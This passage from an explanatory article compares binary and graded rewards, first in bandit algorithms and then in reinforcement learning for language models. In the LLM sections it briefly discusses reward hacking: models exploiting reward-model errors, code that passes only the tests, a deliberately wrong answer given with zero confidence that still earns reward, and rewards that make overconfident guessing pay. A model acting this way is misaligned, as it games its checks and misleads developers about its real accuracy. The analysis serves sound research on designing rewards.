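| 0 or 1, equally often | 1 with probability 0.6, otherwise 0 | 4.9 ln *T* | 4.9 ln *T* |

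When the agent sees only bits, the bound is always the one for the noisiest possible rewards. It is never lower than the bound for full rewards, because a bit generated from the reward and a coin toss is no more useful for telling two distributions apart than the reward itself.

These figures also depend on what the learner already knows. If it knew that each arm always gives the same reward, it would pull each arm once and have a total regret of 0.1, however large *T* is. Seeing only bits would then add much more regret, because the learner would still have to tell two coins apart.

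The formulas describe the long run and can be far off before that. At 100 pulls, 4.9 ln *T* is about 23, but a learner that always pulled the worse arm would lose only 10.

Seeing the full reward also doesn't help a learner that doesn't use the extra information. UCB1 relies only on the arms' averages, and its standard guarantee, which Agrawal and Goyal quote for comparison, limits regret to 8/Δ × ln *T* plus a constant. For these two arms, the first term is 80 ln *T*, much more than Thompson sampling incurs with bits. UCB1 may do considerably better than this upper limit, but it cannot exploit the fact that an arm has returned exactly 0.5 forty times in a row.

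### Algorithms that use the whole reward

Earlier algorithms that reach the lower bound for full rewards had to solve an optimisation problem at every step. *Bandit Algorithms Based on Thompson Sampling for Bounded Reward Distributions* (Riou and Honda, 2020) presents two that don't.

Their Non-parametric TS takes all the rewards an arm has given, adds one imaginary reward of 1, and averages them with random weights. It then pulls the arm with the highest average. If an arm has given 0.5 in each of *n* pulls, its random average exceeds 0.6 only if the imaginary reward gets more than a fifth of the total weight. The weights are drawn uniformly from all sets of nonnegative weights that add up to 1, so this happens with probability 0.8<sup>*n*</sup>, the same expression as in the lower bound. After 40 pulls, the probability is about 1 in 7,500. Thompson sampling with coin flips, after 20 successes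 and 20 failures, still draws a value above 0.6 about one time in ten.

Riou and Honda prove that Non-parametric Thompson sampling (TS) reaches the lower bound for rewards between 0 and 1. They also report that it performs very well over short horizons, where the asymptotic bounds predict performance poorly. *A General Recipe for the Analysis of Randomized Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithms* (2023) lists their work with versions of TS that are optimal for other families of rewards, such as normal distributions.

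Multinomial TS, the other algorithm, is closer to the coin-flip method. It is designed for rewards at *M* + 1 evenly spaced levels from 0 to 1, and it randomly rounds a reward between two levels up or down in a way that preserves the average. For each arm, it keeps one counter per level instead of just two counters. At each step it draws a random set of probabilities for the levels, based on the counts, and calculates the average reward they imply. When *M* = 1, the only levels are 0 and 1, and the algorithm is the same as Thompson sampling with coin flips.

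Using a few more reward levels removes most of the extra regret caused by the coin flip. With levels 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which take two bits to send, the arm whose reward is always 0.5 appears as 1/3 or 2/3 equally often. The hardest alternative to rule out then has a divergence of 0.164, and the regret falls from 4.9 ln *T* to 0.61 ln *T*. With only three levels, 0, 1/2 and 1, the regret falls to 0.45 ln *T*, the same as with full rewards, because 0.5 is one of the levels and the bound depends on the better arm only through its average.

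## Pass-or-fail rewards in the training of language models

In the bandit examples, the binary reward replaced a number that was already available. In mathematics and programming there is often no such number, because an answer is either right or wrong. Developers use that result as the reward when they train language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) write in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that almost all successful reinforcement learning for reasoning used a binary reward for correctness.

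### How a verdict becomes a reward

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek on one of its reasoning models, describes a typical arrangement. The model has to write its final answer to a mathematics problem in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so that a simple program can compare it with the known solution. For programming problems, a compiler and a set of test cases check the answer. DeepSeek also gave an equally weighted reward for following the format, so the total reward was not quite binary.

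The company's training algorithm, GRPO, lets the model attempt each problem several times and compares the attempts with one another. If attempt *i* receives the reward $r_i$, its score is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Suppose a pass is rewarded with 1 and a fail with 0, and two of eight attempts pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing attempt scores 1.73 and each failing one −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failing attempts less likely. Any other pair of rewards would produce the same scores, as long as the reward for passing is higher. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

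This reward is attractive mainly because its average is the share of attempts that pass, which developers usually want to raise. Developers also hope that it is hard to exploit. The alternative is a reward model, a second neural network that learns to score answers, often from human judgments. DeepSeek avoided reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen language models exploit the reward models' errors during large-scale training. The company's earlier *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) described checks by fixed rules as resistant to manipulation. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, adds that a checking program is fast, almost free to run and perfectly consistent. It advises developers to make tasks checkable whenever they can, but says that open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be checked this way.

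These are reasons to prefer a program to a learned judge, but they have little bearing on whether the program should return a binary reward or a graded one. A program can also calculate what share of the tests a piece of code passes, or how much two boxes overlap.

The checkers make mistakes. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) notes that a minimal reward leaves little room for unintended optimisation, but that fixed rules can fail in unusual cases. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) points out that mathematics checkers usually ignore the intermediate steps and sometimes misread the answer, and that no set of tests covers everything a program should do. A model can therefore receive a reward of 1 for a lucky answer or for code that works only on the tests.

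Current practice mixes fixed rules and learned judges. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses rules to check logic, code and instruction following, and a language model to check answers in science and mathematics. In tests over 450 training steps, using the language model did 2.0% better on average than a standard rule-based checker. For research reports, a language model rates each requirement as satisfied, partly satisfied or unsatisfied. These three levels are then reduced to two, because the middle one often disagreed with experts' opinions. The paper reports that this gave clearer signals and faster learning, but it gives no figures.

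### Many right answers with the same score

A problem can have many right answers, or many ways of reaching the same one. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) examines what happens when all of them earn the same reward. In the paper's example, a model has five possible outputs and the checker accepts the first three. Before training, the model produces the five outputs with probabilities 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, so it passes half the time. A policy that always gives the first output has an average reward of 1, and so does any mixture of the first three, so the reward alone gives no reason to prefer one of these policies to another.

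Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model. If *a* is the base model and *q* the trained one, the quantity to maximise is

$$P_q(\text{accepted}) - \beta\, D(q\,\|\,a)$$

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the previous section and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best distribution multiplies the probability of every accepted output by the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$, and then rescales all five probabilities to add up to 1. The three accepted outputs therefore keep their original ratio of 10 : 22 : 18. With β = 0.5, the model passes 88% of the time, and with β = 0.2, 99.3%.

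As β approaches zero, the probabilities approach 0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0 and 0, which is the base model restricted to accepted answers. Dymetman calls this the filtered model. It is also what Russo's success conditioning produces in a single step when the verdict is fixed. The proof that the penalty selects it is short. If the base model passes with probability *A* and *p*\* is the filtered model, then every distribution *q* that contains only accepted answers satisfies

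$$D(q\,\|\,a) = D(q\,\|\,p^*) + \ln\frac{1}{A}$$

The last term is the same for all of them, so the filtered model has the smallest penalty. In the example, its divergence from the base model is 0.69, compared with 2.30 for a model that always gives the first output.

This much is proven, but it assumes that the model can represent any distribution over its outputs. Dymetman compares the filtered model with three other policies to show what can happen if it can't. A near copy of the filtered model passes 93% of the time. A lopsided policy gives the third output with probability 0.88 and the first two with probability 0.05 each, so it passes 98% of the time. The remaining policy always gives the first output. With the penalty included, they score as follows:

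| Policy | Share accepted | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filtered model | 100% | 0.931 | 0.965 | 0.993 |
| Near copy | 93% | 0.886 | 0.908 | 0.926 |
| Lopsided policy | 98% | 0.858 | 0.919 | 0.968 |
| First output only | 100% | 0.770 | 0.885 | 0.977 |

The filtered model has the highest score in every column. If training cannot produce it, the best of the other three is the near copy at β = 0.1, the lopsided policy at 0.05 and the single output at 0.01. A smaller β weakens the penalty, so small differences in the pass rate count for more than closeness to the base model.

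Dymetman argues that language models are often in this position. A model can memorise one right answer just by making one token likely at each point, but to keep all right answers in their original proportions it has to coordinate its choices across the whole text. Weakening the penalty should therefore push the model towards a few answers. He describes this as a qualitative prediction, not a formal guarantee.

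He illustrates it with a tiny model that writes sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. The checker accepts the 9 of the 27 sequences in which the first and last tokens are the same. In the trained model, each token depends only on the previous one, so the model cannot directly match the last token to the first. The base model passes about 35% of the time. With β = 0.2, the trained model puts 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. With β = 0.1, it puts 97% on 000 alone.

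The model has to lose some variety to pass every time. It must always follow a given middle token with the same last token, and that token must also come first. There are three possible middle tokens, so it can then produce at most three of the nine accepted sequences. Dymetman stresses that the same kind of model could stay much closer to the filtered model, but the model that is closest on one of his measures passes only 39% of the time, hardly more often than without training.

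The final step from three sequences to one has a different cause. A model that kept 000, 111 and 222 in their original proportions would also pass every time and would have a smaller penalty than one that only writes 000, so it would score higher. Training apparently got stuck before finding it. Dymetman saw a similar collapse in a less restricted model, even though it could represent the filtered model exactly. That model collapsed when he trained it from the base model with a weak penalty, but much less when he started from a solution for a stronger penalty.

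Dymetman's analysis is meant to explain why real language models, after pass-or-fail training, are right more often on the first attempt but sometimes solve fewer problems than the base model when given many attempts at each. The toy experiment shows that his mechanism can produce such a loss, but not that it is the main cause in large models. His more general treatment shows that a graded reward creates the same tie if it gives every fully correct answer the same top score. One remedy he discusses keeps the binary reward but reverses the comparison, minimising *D*(*p*\* ‖ *q*), which becomes large when the model gives very little probability to some correct answers. In experiments he took part in, objectives closer to this one preserved more variety.

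### Guessing and stated confidence

If a correct answer earns 1, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, a model maximizes its average reward by always guessing. Even an answer with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average. The reward also gives no credit for stating how certain an answer is.

Damani and colleagues change this by having the model state a confidence *q* between 0 and 1 after each answer. If *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

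$$y - (q - y)^2$$

A right answer earns 1 with full confidence and 0.75 with a confidence of 0.5. A wrong answer earns 0 if the model gave it no confidence at all, and −1 if it was certain. If the true chance of being right is *p*, the average reward works out as

$$p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

Damani and colleagues prove that the model does best by stating *q* = *p* and choosing the answer most likely to be right.

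The researchers tested the reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, using 20,000 questions from a modified version of the HotpotQA dataset. Each question normally requires facts from two paragraphs mixed in with others. They removed one of these two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model would often lack the information it needed. They then tested the trained models on new HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets. Calibration error is the average gap, across groups of answers with similar stated confidence, between that confidence and the share of answers that are right.

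| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other datasets | Calibration error on other datasets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Pass or fail | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| With confidence term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The confidence term nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. When the researchers trained on mathematics problems instead, the error was 0.10 with the term and 0.26 without it, and accuracy was almost the same. Pass-or-fail training reduced the error on HotpotQA, though only to 0.37, which is still very large, and it made calibration worse on the other datasets.

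Most of the gain came from the reward. Asking the pass-or-fail model to reason about its uncertainty before stating a confidence reduced its HotpotQA error only from 0.37 to 0.34, whereas the model trained with the confidence term had an error of 0.09 even without that reasoning. Damani and colleagues concede that error on unfamiliar questions is still often high, and that the model can still be very confident in answers that contradict each other.

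Their reward is a number, but a single bit can provide the same incentive on average. Suppose the reward is 1 with probability

$$1 - (q-y)^2$$

and 0 otherwise. For an answer with a chance *p* of being right, the average bit is 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)², which is largest at *q* = *p*, so honesty pays again. With *p* = 0.6, an honest model earns 0.76 on average, and one that always claims certainty earns 0.60.

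However, this bit contains no incentive to be right. A model that gives a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns a 1 every time. Damani and colleagues warn of the same weakness in earlier methods that rewarded calibration alone. The solution is to rescale their full reward, which runs from −1 to 1, and make the bit 1 with probability

$$\frac{1 + y - (q-y)^2}{2}$$

Rescaling does no harm here, since every attempt receives exactly one reward. With *p* = 0.6, honesty now earns an average of 0.68, false certainty 0.60 and a deliberate error 0.50. The usual pass-or-fail reward discourages honesty because it depends only on correctness, and a binary reward that also depends on the stated confidence avoids this problem. Random rounding adds noise, so it would take a few hundred attempts of each kind to tell 0.68 from 0.60 reliably. A developer who can calculate the unrounded reward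 therefore has little reason to round it randomly.

A fixed binary reward can also discourage a model from guessing. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) give a response a reward of 1 if another language model finds no contradiction between it and documents from the web. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns 1. Their Qwen3-8B model learned to abstain and gave 44% fewer wrong answers on PopQA, a set of short factual questions.

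This reward has the opposite flaw, because by itself it never favours an uncertain answer over an abstention. To counter this, Chen and colleagues rely on the penalty for diverging from the base model, which already tends to answer questions. They also stop training if the score on any test of general ability drops by more than 10%. In Dymetman's terms, the reward accepts both right answers and abstentions, and the penalty determines the balance between them.

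### At most one bit per attempt

A single verdict on a long attempt also provides little information per token generated. In Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord compares this with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. Each token in pre-training can provide up to about 16 bits of information early on, and perhaps 3 bits later. A reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it receives a single verdict, so the verdict provides less than 0.0001 bits per token. On tasks that take a million tokens, it provides less than a millionth of a bit per token.

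One bit is the maximum, and a predictable verdict provides less. Dwarkesh Patel, in *bits per sample*, uses the standard formula for the average information in a yes-or-no result with success rate *p*:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

At a success rate of 50%, a pass-or-fail reward provides an average of 1 bit of information per attempt. At 1%, a success provides 6.64 bits and a failure only 0.0145 bits, so the average is 0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145 ≈ 0.08 bits. It therefore takes about twelve attempts at this rate to gain as much information as one attempt provides at 50%.

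Rare successes also make each training step erratic. With GRPO and eight attempts per problem, a success rate of 1% means that all eight fail 92% of the time, and the model then learns nothing from the problem. At 50%, all eight get the same reward less than 1% of the time. In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) calculate the variance of the updates in a simpler training method, which is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the success rate. They call this variance extremely high for small *p*, but it shrinks as *p* approaches zero. The noise does grow relative to the average update, from equal to it at a success rate of 50% to about ten times as large at 1%.

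Li and Ng also observe that a model that always gives the same wrong answer receives no signal to change, and they attribute the false statements of reasoning models to such effects. In their comparisons, models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, or on long reasoning texts from such models, made more false statements than their ordinary counterparts. The comparisons don't isolate the effect of the binary reward, because some of these models were trained only to imitate the texts and never received a reward. Li and Ng say their analysis extends to any bounded reward.

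Ord cautions that these figures are upper limits, and that a model may learn less from either kind of training. A graded reward could provide more than one bit per attempt, though he doubts that a model could use more than a few. He also notes that the value of information depends on what it is about, since whether an attempt succeeded nearly always matters for the task, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a website hardly does.

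*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post that describes itself as speculative, makes this last point its main reply. It claims that reinforcement learning often produces strong gains within ten training steps, which would be nearly impossible with pre-training. It suggests this is because the few bits in the verdicts all concern success at the task, whereas most of what a model learns by predicting tokens does not. The post also claims that a model usually improves less by imitating its own successful attempts than by reinforcement learning, even though imitation provides a signal for every token. It gives no measurements for either claim.

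The post accepts that a few bits are enough only if the base model is already close to the desired behaviour. One measure of this distance is Dymetman's formula for the divergence between the filtered model and the base model, which is log₂(1/*A*) bits, where *A* is the base model's pass rate. The divergence is 1 bit per problem if the base model passes half the time and 6.6 bits if it passes 1% of the time. Patel makes a similar point about pass rates and argues that developers should keep them near the middle, for instance by making the problems harder as the model improves.

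Ord explains the success of reinforcement learning differently. He suspects that it works well on the tasks developers choose, but that the shortage of information makes the gains narrow. If he is right, a model's results on mathematics and programming tests would predict its other abilities less reliably than they used to.

### Binary and graded rewards on the same tasks

Graded rewards have a clear advantage when almost no attempt passes. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) scores answers against lists of criteria. When only a perfect answer earned a reward, 21 of 6,000 answers earned one, and answers that scored 0.92 earned 0. The model answered each question six times, so at least 979 of the 1,000 groups of six answers provided no signal. With graded rewards, 62.2% of answers earned something. Most of this difference is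 due to the very strict threshold. A binary reward with a pass mark of 0.8, for example, would have accepted more answers.

Graded rewards can also help when the answer is a number. *T2I-Eval-R1* (2025) trains a model to rate pictures that other programs generated from descriptions. Replacing a continuous reward with a binary one lowered the model's results on every benchmark. The loss was smaller when the model compared two pictures, a task with three possible answers. *BOW* (2025) explains more generally that a binary reward cannot distinguish an answer that is nearly right from one that is far off.

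In other experiments, the two kinds of reward produced nearly equal results. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters to answer questions, once with a reward for an exact match and once with partial credit for overlapping words. The researchers changed nothing else and counted only exact matches in the final tests. Across five benchmarks, the model averaged 48.0 with the binary reward and 48.2 with partial credit. Partial credit gained 1.2 points on HotpotQA and 1.8 on MuSiQue, another set of questions that require several facts, so it must have lost about 2 points in total on the other three.

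*R3S* (2026) found a small advantage for the binary reward in training a model to translate mathematics problems. The binary reward depends only on whether a translation allows at least one correct solution. The graded version gives 0.5 instead of 1 if problem solvers do much worse on the translation than on the English original. Final accuracy was 47.4% with the binary reward and 46.8% with the graded one. The researchers consider the binary reward more robust when only a few solution attempts per translation are possible, since a success rate estimated from a few attempts is unreliable.

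Differences this small are weak evidence, particularly because both experiments used models from the Qwen family. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) reports a finding that random and even incorrect rewards worked as well as correct ones for some models, including Qwen2.5-Math. An improvement after training therefore doesn't always show that the reward was informative.

Chen and colleagues report the largest advantage for a binary reward. Their reward reduced the rate of false claims in long answers from 76.2% to 45.8%, while a continuous reward based on the share of correct claims reduced it to 51.7%. The score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell by 1.4% with the binary reward and 22.8% with the continuous one. Chen and colleagues argue that a model can raise a continuous score by changing its style, and that the binary reward makes this harder. But the binary reward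 also checks the whole response for contradictions, while the continuous one extracts claims and checks each separately. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the reward being binary.

Shang and colleagues identify a way in which partial credit can do harm even if every grade is accurate. In a simplified model of training, each answer's tendency to become more likely is its current probability multiplied by the difference between its reward and the average reward. Suppose a model gives a fully correct answer 1% of the time, a half-correct one 30% of the time and a worthless one otherwise. If a half-correct answer earns 0.5, the average reward is 0.16, and the tendencies are

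$$0.30 \times (0.5 - 0.16) = 0.102 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.01 \times (1 - 0.16) = 0.0084$$

for the half-correct and the fully correct answer. Training mainly reinforces the half-correct answer, at twelve times the rate of the correct one. Shang and colleagues prove that this can stall progress for an arbitrarily long time. If a half-correct answer earns 0, only the fully correct answer becomes more likely.

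The proof assumes that training uses exact averages over all possible answers. In practice, training uses samples, and this model would give no fully correct answer in 92% of groups of eight. In those groups, a binary reward would provide no signal, while partial credit would mostly favour half-correct answers. Training the base model further on similar problems, or starting with easier ones, makes correct answers more common and reduces both difficulties.
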